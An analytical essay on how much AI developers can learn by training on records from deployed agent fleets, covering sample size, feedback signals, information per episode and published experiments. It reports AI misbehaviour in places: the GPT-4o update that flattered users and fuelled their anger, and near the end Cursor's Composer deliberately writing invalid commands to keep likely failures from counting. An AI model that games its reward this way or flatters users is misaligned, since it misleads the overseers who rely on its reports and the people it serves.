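Even records that look different may have something in common. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a certain type of repair works, and has *n* attempts to average over. If the attempts are independent, the uncertainty (variance) of the average falls in proportion to 1/*n*. But if a software update breaks a widely used tool for a week, thousands of attempts fail together, and counting them all as separate evidence exaggerates what the developer knows. If every pair of attempts has the same correlation *r*, the effective sample size is

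*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

This is the number of independent attempts that would give an equally precise average. It equals *n* when *r* = 0 and one when *r* = 1, since the developer then learns the same thing from every attempt. For values of *r* in between, it cannot exceed 1/*r*, however large *n* is.

| Attempts | Effective sample size with *r* = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 99 |
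| 1 million | 99.99 |

If every two attempts have a correlation of 0.01, a million attempts are worth no more than 100 independent ones, even though a correlation that small would be very hard to notice in any two records. A fleet's attempts are likely to be correlated because every copy has the same weights and tends to make the same mistakes.

The formula assumes the same correlation between all pairs of attempts, but often the correlation exists mainly within groups. Suppose 10,000 firms make 100 attempts each, and attempts have a correlation of 0.01 within a firm and none between firms. Each firm then contributes about 50 effective attempts, and the total is about 500,000 instead of 100. The formula also applies only to the precision of a single average. A model that reads about a million different faults can learn a million different facts, and the limit of 100 does not apply to them.

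### How the number of distinct situations grows

For separate lessons, it is better to count how many different situations the fleet has met. Linguists face a similar problem when they count the different words in a growing collection of text. New words keep appearing, but more and more slowly, and the total roughly follows the formula

*V* = *K* × *n*^*β*,

where *n* is the number of words read, *V* is the number of different ones, and *K* and *β* are constants, with *β* between 0 and 1. If situations at work follow the same pattern with *β* = 0.5, their number grows as the square root of the number of episodes. A million times more episodes then give a thousand times more situations.

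Under the square-root rule, a large fleet has a much smaller advantage. OpenAI's agents do an estimated 50 million runs a day, which amounts to 625 working lives of practice, but those runs would contain only 25 times as many distinct situations as one working life. After a year, the fleet would have 228,000 working lives of practice and about 480 times as many distinct situations as one working life.

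The results depend heavily on *β*. A million times more episodes would give about 63 times more situations with *β* = 0.3 and about 16,000 times more with *β* = 0.7. The square root is a convenient middle value rather than a measurement. The rule also assumes that the same curve describes one person's career and the whole fleet. This probably undercounts the fleet's situations, because a roofer meets roofing problems for 40 years while agents work in hundreds of occupations at once. Finally, the rule assumes an unlimited and unchanging supply of situations. If an occupation has only 5,000 kinds of problem, the curve will flatten. If new software and new laws keep creating problems, the count will rise faster than the curve predicts, although some old lessons will become useless.

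### The case for rare events

Patel doubts that a millionth AI consultant would add much, and suggested in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that the benefit of learning from deployment might follow a power law in the number of copies. Each tenfold increase in copies would then multiply the benefit by the same modest factor, which is about 3.2 under the square-root rule.

One reply to Patel is that many jobs have a much longer tail of unusual cases than consulting does. On this view, even the billionth copy of an AI researcher would meet something important and new, and the same may be true of physical work. An agent that handles 95% of a job's situations can help a worker but not replace her, because the other 5% still need a person. Handling those last few percent could therefore be worth more than handling all the rest.

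Simple probability supports the part of this reply about finding rare cases. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs in one task out of ten million. A programmer who completes 80,000 one-hour tasks in her career has a 0.8% chance of seeing it. A fleet with 50 million runs a day would encounter it about five times a day. Even if the developer could train on only a tenth of those runs, it would have about 180 examples in a year. A human profession would need a good system for reporting accidents to collect examples that fast.

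But slow learning is most harmful in rare cases. A person may need to see a dangerous fault only once to remember it. If a model needs 10,000 examples, 180 a year are not enough, and the egg questions don't make up for the shortage. The volume of data compensates for poor sample efficiency where examples are plentiful, but the model tends to handle those cases well already. The developer also has to notice the rare fault. Typing errors, jokes and broken files are rare too, so an automatic search for unusual records would return many of them.

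The answer therefore depends on the occupation. Research seems to have a longer tail of rare cases than routine bookkeeping, and a developer could measure how much longer.

### Testing it on a sample

A developer could begin with a random sample of, say, 100,000 episodes that it is allowed to train on. It would leave out the model's own words and group the episodes into situations. People who know the work should decide whether two cases belong in the same group by asking whether someone who had handled one would already know how to handle the other. A group should be broader than a single invoice but narrower than all of accounting.

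Suppose this gives 24,000 situations, of which 12,000 occur only once. A method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking then estimates the probability that the next episode will be new. It is the number of situations seen once divided by the number of episodes:

12,000/100,000 = 12%.

The developer can also estimate *β* from the sample. Under the growth formula, the share of situations that occur only once approaches *β* in large samples, and here that share is 12,000/24,000, or 0.5. The developer can check the estimate by counting situations in smaller parts of the sample. If *β* is 0.5, a quarter of the episodes should contain about half of the situations.

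Such estimates are fairly reliable for a sample up to about twice the size of the original, but 50 million daily runs are 500 times as many as 100,000. The developer would have to repeat the count on larger and larger samples to find out whether the curve flattens. It should also compare different months. If 12% of this month's episodes are new compared with all earlier months, and that share stays near 12% as the archive grows, the world is producing new situations as fast as the fleet records them.

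The correlation between attempts can be estimated from how much the failure rate varies from day to day. Suppose agents attempt a certain repair 10,000 times a day and fail 10% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the daily failure rate would have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. If the actual standard deviation is 1 point, the variance is about 11 times what it would be with independent attempts. Setting 1 + 9,999*r* equal to 11.1 gives a correlation of *r* ≈ 0.001, so a day's attempts are worth at most about 1,000 independent ones, however many there are.

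None of these counts measures how much a model gains from the extra records. To find out, the developer could train copies on 1%, 10% and all of the sample and test them on later episodes. Suh and Chang did something similar with a classifier that had to tell three datasets apart, where random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. The classifier was right 65.3% of the time when trained on 400 conversations from each dataset, and 72.5% when trained on 40,000. So 1% of the data gave about four fifths of the improvement over guessing. Recognizing a dataset is much easier than learning a job, and mistakes in recognizing one do no harm. A test for a job should score rare and high-stakes cases separately, because a model could improve a great deal on them while its average score hardly moved.

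## What the records say about success and failure

Even when a record is new and available for training, the developer may not be able to tell from it whether the model did well. Many records contain some clue, such as a rating, a complaint in the next message, an edit or a test result. Others become informative only weeks later, when someone finds out how the work turned out. These signals vary greatly in how common and how reliable they are.

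### Ratings

Chatbots usually have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but few people press them. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's engineers use. The 372 developers in their sample had about 6,300 conversations with it, totaling about 36,000 turns. They rated 0.6% of the turns, and only 2% of the conversations had any rating.

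At that rate, ChatGPT's estimated 4.5 billion messages a day would still produce 27 million ratings a day. But those ratings would come from users who felt strongly enough to click, and a click doesn't show what was good or bad about the answer. It also measures the user's opinion rather than whether the answer was correct. As Nam and colleagues point out, a developer may be annoyed by a correct answer she doesn't understand, or pleased with one that is subtly wrong.

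People give much more feedback when they have agreed to. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) reports 96 feedback submissions for 111 conversations among 11 users of an agent that helps interpret genetic data. An AI company could recruit panels of professionals to give feedback, but the number of ratings would then depend on the size of the panels and would not grow with the fleet.

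### What users write next

A user's next message is a more plentiful source of feedback. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, examined 300 chats from the LMSYS collection in which the user wrote more than once. After removing chats that were offensive or not in English, they found explicit feedback in 77 of the remaining 223. Of the 101 cases of feedback, 37 were repeated or rephrased requests, 31 pointed out an error, 24 asked for clarification and nine were praise. Users have more reason to correct a model than to thank it, because a correction may improve the next answer.

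WildChat shows a similar pattern. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a model to classify WildChat's user messages. About 26.5% were new attempts at the same request with some feedback, nearly 5% repeated the request without comment, and 1.25% were praise. After the fifth turn, attempts with feedback made up 83% of messages. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports hand labels for 34 WildChat conversations, in which 85 of the 86 user messages from the fifth turn on contained feedback.

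These counts are generous, because they include requests such as labeling an axis on a chart. Someone who asks for a shorter cover letter may not have known she wanted it shorter until she saw the first version. Automatic detection adds more errors. In chats that Don-Yehiya and colleagues had labeled, their program flagged 134 cases, 58 of them correctly, and missed 43 others. Nam and colleagues had a model score the mood of each follow-up message. It found a positive or negative mood in about 8% of turns, 13 times the number of turns that had ratings, and its results matched human judgments three quarters of the time.

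OpenAI's own usage study, by Chatterji and colleagues, found far more satisfaction than the older chats showed. According to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), positive follow-ups outnumbered negative ones by more than four to one in mid-2025. The ratio was about seven to one for self-expression and two to one for technical help. Better models may explain part of the difference, and OpenAI's classifier may have counted signs of satisfaction short of outright praise. But the ratio deserves little weight, because the people who checked the labels hardly agreed on which interactions were good. Their agreement score was 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

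Programmers complain more often. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. In the Claude Code sessions, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, or 50% counting interruptions. These developers are early adopters, and other users may be less demanding.

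Many failures draw no reaction from the user. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had a model assess 100,000 WildChat conversations, and it found some kind of failure in 63%. In 79% of the failures the user gave no sign of a problem, in 12% the problem was visible, and the rest were mixed. Often the user accepted a confident wrong answer, or the model answered a slightly different question and neither side noticed. Most often the user left. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), which uses the same categories, describes this last type as the hardest to identify, because the user sends no message that would reveal the problem.

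The 79% probably overstates the problem for longer conversations. In 63% of the sampled conversations, the user wrote only one message and so had no chance to complain. In conversations with several messages, 50% of failures were invisible. Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the old single-message prompts. The newer models failed much less often. Most of their failures were still invisible, but this was almost certain because no user saw those answers.

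### Edits, tests and later outcomes

Records of edits show which lines of a model's code users kept and which they deleted, so they are much more specific than a thumbs-down. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in a commit, a saved version of the project. Users deleted about 30% of the agents' code, and the agents rewrote about 8% themselves.

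Acceptance is a weaker signal than deletion, because people accept work they haven't checked. When agents wrote almost all the committed code, users kept 65% of what the agents produced, more than in sessions where users and agents shared the writing. But these commits introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, nearly four times the rate for commits written by people alone. A developer who rewarded acceptance would therefore risk rewarding code that nobody had read. Chats often contain no record of acceptance, since a user can copy a paragraph into a letter without telling the model.

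Test results are more objective, arrive within minutes, and are fairly common in programming. Anthropic counted them among its evidence for verified successes. But a test covers only what its author thought of. A test of whether a new feature works could easily miss the security flaws that Baumann and colleagues found with a separate scanning program. Few tasks outside programming and mathematics come with a test.

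The best evidence about a piece of work is often what happens to it weeks later, but the fleet's records usually omit this. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) examines who changes agent-written code after a project has adopted it. People made 87.7% of the changes (1,816 of 2,070). An AI company can see the changes its own agent makes, but it needs access to the project to see the rest. Agents account for a larger share of the changes when the observation window is short, because Devin, one of the coding agents, revises its own code soon after adoption. A change also doesn't necessarily mean that the code was bad, since programmers change good code to add features.

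Whether users come back is easier to observe, but it is weak evidence about the quality of any single answer. Nam and colleagues compared the average mood of each developer's messages over four weeks with whether she used the assistant in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, so mood accounted for only about 2% of the variation in later use. And if a legal brief fails in court six months after an API customer's agent drafted it, the AI company will usually have deleted the record by then.

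### How a signal becomes an update

Supervised fine-tuning makes each token of a good answer more likely, just as pretraining does with its text. The developer therefore needs the good answer itself, and a user's complaint can help produce one. Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite each unsatisfactory answer using what the user wrote next. If the user had asked for statistics, the rewrite included them.

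Reward modeling uses comparisons. The developer collects pairs of answers with a label for the better one, and trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r*. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1/(1 + *e*^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that the user prefers A is 73%. Training widens the gap between the scores a little if the user preferred A, and narrows it by more if the user preferred B, because the prediction was then further off. The finished reward model can score answers that nobody rated, which makes a small number of ratings much more useful but also spreads any bias in them.

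GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning, compares several of the model's attempts at the same task. Suppose a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and two of eight attempts pass. The average score is 0.25, so the method strengthens each successful attempt in proportion to 0.75 and weakens each failed one in proportion to 0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

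A deployment record normally contains only one attempt. To get the other seven, the developer has to recreate the files and tools the agent was using, and sometimes the user. Researchers have turned some of the sessions that Baumann and colleagues published into tasks that a model can repeat with a simulated user. Recreating these conditions is easier for work on public code than for work in an insurer's claims system.

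### Which step deserves the credit

An agent may take dozens of actions before anyone finds out whether it succeeded. Researchers then have to divide the credit or blame among those actions, a problem they call credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the field, describes it as the main bottleneck in training on final results and puts agent runs at ten to more than 100 turns.

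*Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) criticizes GRPO and similar methods for scoring whole runs without identifying the step that changed the outcome. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps to repair a payroll program. It deletes a needed file in step 12 but does everything else well, and the final test fails. These methods would discourage all 50 steps equally. If the test had passed despite the deletion, they would have encouraged deleting the file.

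With enough runs, the errors average out. Suppose half of the runs include a certain action, and it raises the success rate from 40% to 60%. By the usual standard of two standard errors, it takes about 100 runs to distinguish that 20-point difference from chance. If the action raises the rate by only two points, it takes about 10,000. A large fleet has that many runs for common actions, so volume makes up for vague feedback on those, but it can't for a mistake that agents have made only five times.

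One remedy is to compare individual steps. If many runs reach the same situation and then diverge, the developer can check which choice led to more successes. But few long runs pass through exactly the same situation, so these comparisons are noisy. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two kinds of credit. It relies more on the step-by-step comparison where the model gave its action a low probability, on the theory that those are the real decisions. The method had the highest average success rates of those compared in two simulated environments, one for household tasks and one for shopping, with models of 1.5 and 7 billion weights. Frontier models working inside real companies are a much harder case. Other researchers have a second model judge each step or estimate how much progress the agent has made, which introduces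 the second model's errors.

### Bits per episode

Even with perfect credit assignment, a pass-or-fail result contains very little information. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the average information in the result is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

A single success-or-failure verdict provides at most 1 bit of information on average, when the probability of success *p* is 0.5. At *p* = 0.99, the average is about 0.08 bits. Most of that comes from failures, which carry 6.6 bits each but occur only about once in 100 runs. The 1-bit limit does not depend on the length of the run, so it also applies to a day's work with one verdict at the end.

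Toby Ord compares this with pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. A model choosing among 100,000 possible tokens could learn up to about 16 bits from each token of human text. Ord estimates about 3 bits once the model knows the language, because most tokens are then fairly predictable. In reinforcement learning, the model gets at most one bit after writing perhaps 10,000 tokens of reasoning, which is less than 0.0001 bits per token. On long agent tasks it may write a million tokens first, which lowers the rate to less than 0.000001 bits per token.

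Ord checks the pretraining figure against GPT-4, whose weights he estimates could hold about 3 bits per token of training text. The same check fails for Llama 3 70B, whose weights can hold only about 0.075 bits per token, so that model can't have stored most of the information in its training text. But 0.075 bits is still 750 times as much as 0.0001 bits.

Records of success and failure contain little information, even across a whole fleet. If OpenAI learned the result of each of an estimated 50 million agent runs a day, and half of them failed, it would gain at most 50 million bits a day, or about six megabytes. At 3 bits per token, that is as much information as about 17 million tokens of human text, which is less than a tenth of the language a person encounters by age 20.

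Patel adds that training rarely stays near the 50% success rate, where results are most informative. He gives the example of an untrained model learning to complete "The sky is" by trial and error. If it chooses among 100,000 tokens, being told that the right word is "blue" gives it nearly 17 bits, while being told that a random guess was wrong gives it almost none. He also argues that each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes about the same amount of computing power. A model that started with almost no successes would therefore spend most of its training learning very little per attempt. Deployed models start with much higher success rates on ordinary tasks. The attempts that teach them little are mainly on tasks where they nearly always succeed and on the new skills that would be most worth learning.

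Ord notes that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and it may learn less than either. He also accepts that one bit about success at a task can be more useful than the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website. Patel similarly notes that pretraining text seldom shows a model how to correct its own mistakes. In a later paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that using about 10,000 times more computation for reinforcement learning improves a model as much as letting it reason 100 times longer.

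Reinforcement learning has nevertheless produced very strong models. Ord argues that this is because it teaches narrow skills in great depth, while pretraining supplies breadth. Patel's contrast between GPT-6's mathematics and its video editing fits this explanation well. This narrowness is a serious problem for pooled learning, which is supposed to make a model competent at many different jobs at once.

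### What else a trajectory contains

The best reply is that a developer doesn't have to reduce a trajectory to its final result. Patel himself observes that an experienced entrepreneur learned very little from whether her last company succeeded or failed, and a great deal from what she saw while running it. The table applies this to the earlier 50-step agent run, in which tools returned 75,000 tokens. The table's figures are rough upper limits.

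| What the developer uses | Bits |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail, 99% success rate | 0.08 |
| Pass or fail, 50% success rate | 1 |
| Which one of the 50 steps was wrong | 5.6 |
| A right-or-wrong grade for each step, 90% right | 23 |
| A written correction of 272 characters | 270 |
| Everything the tools returned, at 3 bits per token | 225,000 |

The 272 characters are the average length of a WildChat message that retries a request with feedback, according to Jin and colleagues, and the table counts one bit per character. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show how such a message can produce a separate signal for every token of the earlier answer. Suppose a user asks for YES or NO only, the model writes a full sentence, and the user objects. The training program shows the model the objection and recalculates how likely each token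 of its original answer would have been. "YES" stays likely, while the words after it become much less so. For token *i*, the signal is

log(probability after reading the objection / probability before).

Training then makes the model less likely to produce the tokens with negative values. This also partly solves the credit problem, because the objection helps locate the fault. This method works only if the model interprets the user's objection correctly, and many failures draw no objection.

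The figure for tool outputs is the least certain. Much of what tools return is text the model could have predicted, or useless log entries. But even at a thirtieth of the rate in the table, the figure would be 7,500 bits. A model trained to predict these outputs would learn how a company's software behaves. It might not make better decisions as a result, and the final result may still be needed to tell whether it does.

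In games, a program can also learn more from each attempt by searching ahead. A reader of Patel's essay pointed out that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, learned to imitate the stronger moves it found this way. This gave it hundreds of bits per game instead of one. Searching ahead is easy in Go because the program can simulate any move exactly, but an agent can't try out 100 replies to a customer to see which one keeps her business. Partial credit also has limits. A score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones.

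### When training rewards approval

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model, made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25. By April 27, the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

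OpenAI had combined several changes that looked beneficial individually, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. The company's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI didn't measure how much the ratings or any other change contributed.

The checks before release failed for a related reason. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model anyway. The user trial relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the training, so it was unlikely to reveal that the ratings were the problem. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it planned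 to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is sensible, but long-term satisfaction is much harder to observe than a click.

Approval can be a useful signal and still lead training to favor flattery if it is given too much weight. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the total reward is quality plus *w* times approval, the honest answer gets the higher reward when *w* is below 0.5. Above 0.5, the flattering answer does, even though the answers and the accuracy of the ratings haven't changed.

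Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found evidence of this tension in more than 500,000 rated Claude conversations. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or lead her to hand over personal decisions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently come to believe something false. But the share was well below average where users had acted on the model's advice, for instance by sending a former partner a message the model had written, often because they already regretted it. Ratings were a useful warning only if the harm became apparent within the conversation, and were otherwise misleading.

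A reward model may reduce the bias without removing it. Sharma and colleagues used a standard reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to invite harmful ones. The rate of harmful answers changed little, so the reward model neither reproduced nor corrected users' apparent preference for them.

Other measures of engagement have similar faults. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) reports that chatbots tuned to get replies or prolong conversations became more controversial or unfriendly. Even sincere praise can be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that users in the LMSYS chats often praised a model for complying with requests it should have refused.

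More data reduces random error but does not remove a bias like this. Suppose flattering answers get 85% approval and honest ones 80%. With 10,000 ratings of each, the standard error of the difference is about half a percentage point, so the developer can be practically certain that users prefer flattery. With a million of each, the estimate of that preference would be ten times more precise. But to find out which answers left people better off, the developer would need to know what happened to them afterwards.

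## What happened when systems were trained on very large amounts of experience

Several research groups and companies have trained models on records of real use and measured whether the models got better. The research groups' experiments have clear baselines but use small models and public chat collections. Companies train on far more data and publish much less about its effect. Makers of self-driving cars, robots and game-playing programs have also trained on large amounts of experience, with very different results.

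### Training on old chats

Jin and colleagues at Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on users' messages from WildChat, with Llama writing new answers. In their rewriting method, the model revised answers that users had objected to, and the researchers trained it to prefer the revision to the original. In their scoring method, the model wrote 64 answers to each request, a reward model scored them based on what that user had liked before, and the researchers trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one.

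Each method had a control that left out the feedback or the user's history. OpenAI's o3 model then compared the trained models' answers with ChatGPT's original ones in later conversations from 100 users. The table also gives scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of how well a model follows instructions.

| Training | Win rate against ChatGPT's answers | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
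| Rewriting without feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewriting with feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Scoring without user history | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Scoring with user history | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Rewriting with user feedback gained 19.5 points against ChatGPT's answers, but the control gained 13.8 without any. On AlpacaEval, the feedback added only half a point. It mainly helped the model suit individual users. Most of the general improvement came from practice on realistic requests, with a reward model helping to identify good answers.

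The reward model discarded any revision that scored below the original answer, and Jin and colleagues also filtered out low-quality examples. Without this filtering, the gain against ChatGPT's answers shrank from over 20 points to 2.5. The method therefore gained little from raw chat records until a model trained on other data had filtered them.

Training on conversations from 1,268 users also worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten users. This supports one part of the amortization argument, since a fleet interacts with far more people than any single worker does, but the experiment didn't test how much the millionth user would add.

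The same team reported that average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. But the feedback in that experiment came from simulated users, who pointed to the faulty step in 10,000 wrong solutions to math problems. They could do this because human annotators had already checked every step. Most real users who need help with a problem can't identify the wrong step that reliably.

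Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models on users' follow-up messages without a reward model, by measuring how each message changed the probability the model gave its own earlier answer. They used four open models, with 4 to 8 billion weights, and 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected because they contained complaints, corrections or requests for revision. The gains were mostly modest. Qwen3-8B, for example, rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval and from 62.5% to 63.3% on a test of knowledge. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard math and coding problems.

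When the team replaced the selected conversations with a random sample of the same size, Qwen3-8B's gain on AlpacaEval fell from 2.6 points to 1.4. On hard math and coding, the model lost 0.6 points instead of gaining 1.5. The selection had kept only about 3% of WildChat. A large volume of conversations is useful because it lets a developer be this selective without running short of data. Keeping 3% of ChatGPT's estimated 1.5 billion daily conversations would still leave 45 million a day.

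The method of training mattered more than the choice of conversations. Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the chatbot answers in the selected conversations. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9% to 18.9%, whereas their other method had raised it by eight points using the same conversations. Its score on following precise instructions fell from 81.9% to 73.2%. Some of the answers came from older and weaker models, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

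Their most impressive result came from very little data. A simulated user preferred short, casual answers suited to beginners. After 50 exchanges, the trained model's answers beat the original model's in over 85% of comparisons, and after 200, in over 95%. When the user's preferences reversed, the model soon adapted. In another test, it learned three compatible preferences one after another without losing the earlier ones.

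So a model's weights can adapt quickly to one person, at least when the person's taste is consistent and the model already has the necessary skill. Qwen3 could already write casually before training and only had to learn to do so by default, which is easier than learning an unfamiliar job.

### Learning every night for up to a year

Jin and colleagues expect much larger gains from a deployed model that keeps learning from its own conversations. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested a small version of this idea. A model with 0.6 billion weights attempted 30 tasks a day, and each night a training program updated a small set of added weights using the attempts a judge had accepted. Kongsilp ran 127 of these "lives", which lasted between six days and a year. Most took place in WebShop, a simulated online store where the model must find and buy a product that matches a request.

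When the judge had access to the true outcome, the model's average score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week, and then stopped rising. One of these runs continued for a year with no visible improvement after the second week. It scored 64 on day 14, after 420 attempts, and 61 on day 365, after nearly 11,000.

The model had learned only to complete the purchase. It bought something on 19% of the test tasks before training and on 99% after two weeks, but the products matched the requests no better than before. This is partly because of how Kongsilp set up the training. The judge accepted any purchase that scored at least 50 out of 100, so the training did not favour better ones, and each night's training replayed only the 150 most recent examples. Simply accumulating extra attempts did not help, though a better design might have gained more from them.

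When the judge was unreliable, more experience eventually made the model worse. When the model judged its own work with the user's comments in view, its score rose from 15 to a peak of about 52 around day six, then fell back to 15 by day 14. After a year it averaged 5. Kongsilp tried four ways of arranging the added weights to protect earlier learning, but none prevented the decline.

Kongsilp then had a separate model judge each attempt from the user's reaction. The simulated users behaved fairly realistically, and some warmly thanked the agent for trying before they left, even though it had failed to help them. An early version of the judge often misclassified this as praise. Three of the five lives that used it collapsed after the first night, when each had learned from one to three polite goodbyes. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result.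 It misclassified 1.0% of such goodbyes and polite complaints as successes, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version.

Four of the five lives with the improved judge scored 53 to 60 on day 14, close to those trained on true outcomes. But by day 60 they had fallen to 9 to 22, although at least 90% of their lessons came from successful attempts. They learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 when the judge had access to the true outcome. Kongsilp suspects that having so few lessons contributed to the decline but has not tested this. In earlier two-week experiments, seven of the eight lives that learned anything from clear user verdicts scored 34 to 61 after at most seven lessons, while lives trained on true outcomes scored around 62 after about 250.

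Across 97 two-week lives, models with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (correlation −0.81). This is partly circular, because a collapsed model has only failures to learn from. The first night gives better evidence, since all the models started at about the same level. In 20 lives judged by user reactions, seven models learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of them ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, one never learned anything and ended at 6, and the rest ended at 28 or above.

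In a large fleet, thousands of good lessons would outweigh a single bad one, but the fleet would still suffer from a mistake that most users make. In a simulated customer service test called τ²-bench, the customers couldn't see the company's database, so they often thanked the agent for bookings it had got wrong. The judge that chose conversations for training read the customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. A model with 1.7 billion weights that learned from them fell from completing 23% of test tasks to 4% in 30 days. With 1,000 times as many conversations, 80% of the lessons would still have been wrong.

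In that test, the same model's overall success rate fell from 23% to 13% even when it learned only from real successes. About three quarters of its lessons came from airline bookings, the easiest tasks for it. Its success on airline tasks rose from 28% to 35%, but its success with phone plans, which it never practiced, fell from 32% to 10%. The sizes of these changes are uncertain because each condition had only three lives and the tests were short. Still, a developer that pools records from real work would face a similar imbalance, because agents succeed most often at certain kinds of task, and would need to correct for it.

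All of these models were tiny and the users were simulated. Larger models probably judge their own work better, so they may decline more slowly or not at all.

### Cursor's code completion

The best-documented product trained on live use is Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. In August, the company announced that SpaceX had completed its purchase of it (Cursor, 2026). By December, the product had become Grok Build, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026).

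Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which she accepts by pressing Tab. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that it handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor releases a version to users, records which suggestions they accept, adjusts the model's weights, and releases the next version. Each cycle takes an hour and a half to two hours, and the model handles about 33 million requests in two hours.

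A simplified version of the reward gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for staying silent. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the average reward for showing it is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The model therefore earns more by making a suggestion when its chance of acceptance is above 25%, and by staying silent otherwise.

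The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed. If programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject 49 instead of 70. That is an improvement for people who find bad suggestions distracting, but the training seems to have taught the model mainly when not to make a suggestion, and much less about how to write code that programmers want.

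Tab is well suited to learning from large amounts of experience. Each suggestion is short, so credit assignment is easy, and the training program receives the user's response to every suggestion shown.

The timing of the data matters as much as the amount. The formula Cursor uses to adjust the weights is exact only for suggestions made by the current version of the model, and after an update, the old records describe the choices of a previous version. This is why Cursor releases new versions so often instead of training on a large archive. For this kind of learning, a year of stored records may be much less useful than the same number of new ones.

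### Cursor's coding agent

Cursor applies a similar method to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each cycle collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts all of the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if it is no worse than the previous one. The whole process takes about five hours.

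Developers usually train coding agents in simulated environments. The Cursor team argues that a programmer is much harder to simulate than the programmer's computer, and that training on live use avoids this problem. Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users at the same time. With the version trained on live use, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages, and responses came 10.3% faster.

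These gains are useful but small for the amount of experience. Each cycle processes at least a few working lives' worth of conversation, and Cursor doesn't report how many cycles produced the gains. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the reward is noisy and that training needs large batches to make any progress. Repeated updates could add up to a large improvement, but the published figures don't show whether they do.

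Composer also found ways to get better rewards without doing better work. An agent uses tools by writing commands in a set format. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid command, so Composer learned to write invalid commands on purpose when it was likely to fail, which kept the failure from counting against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

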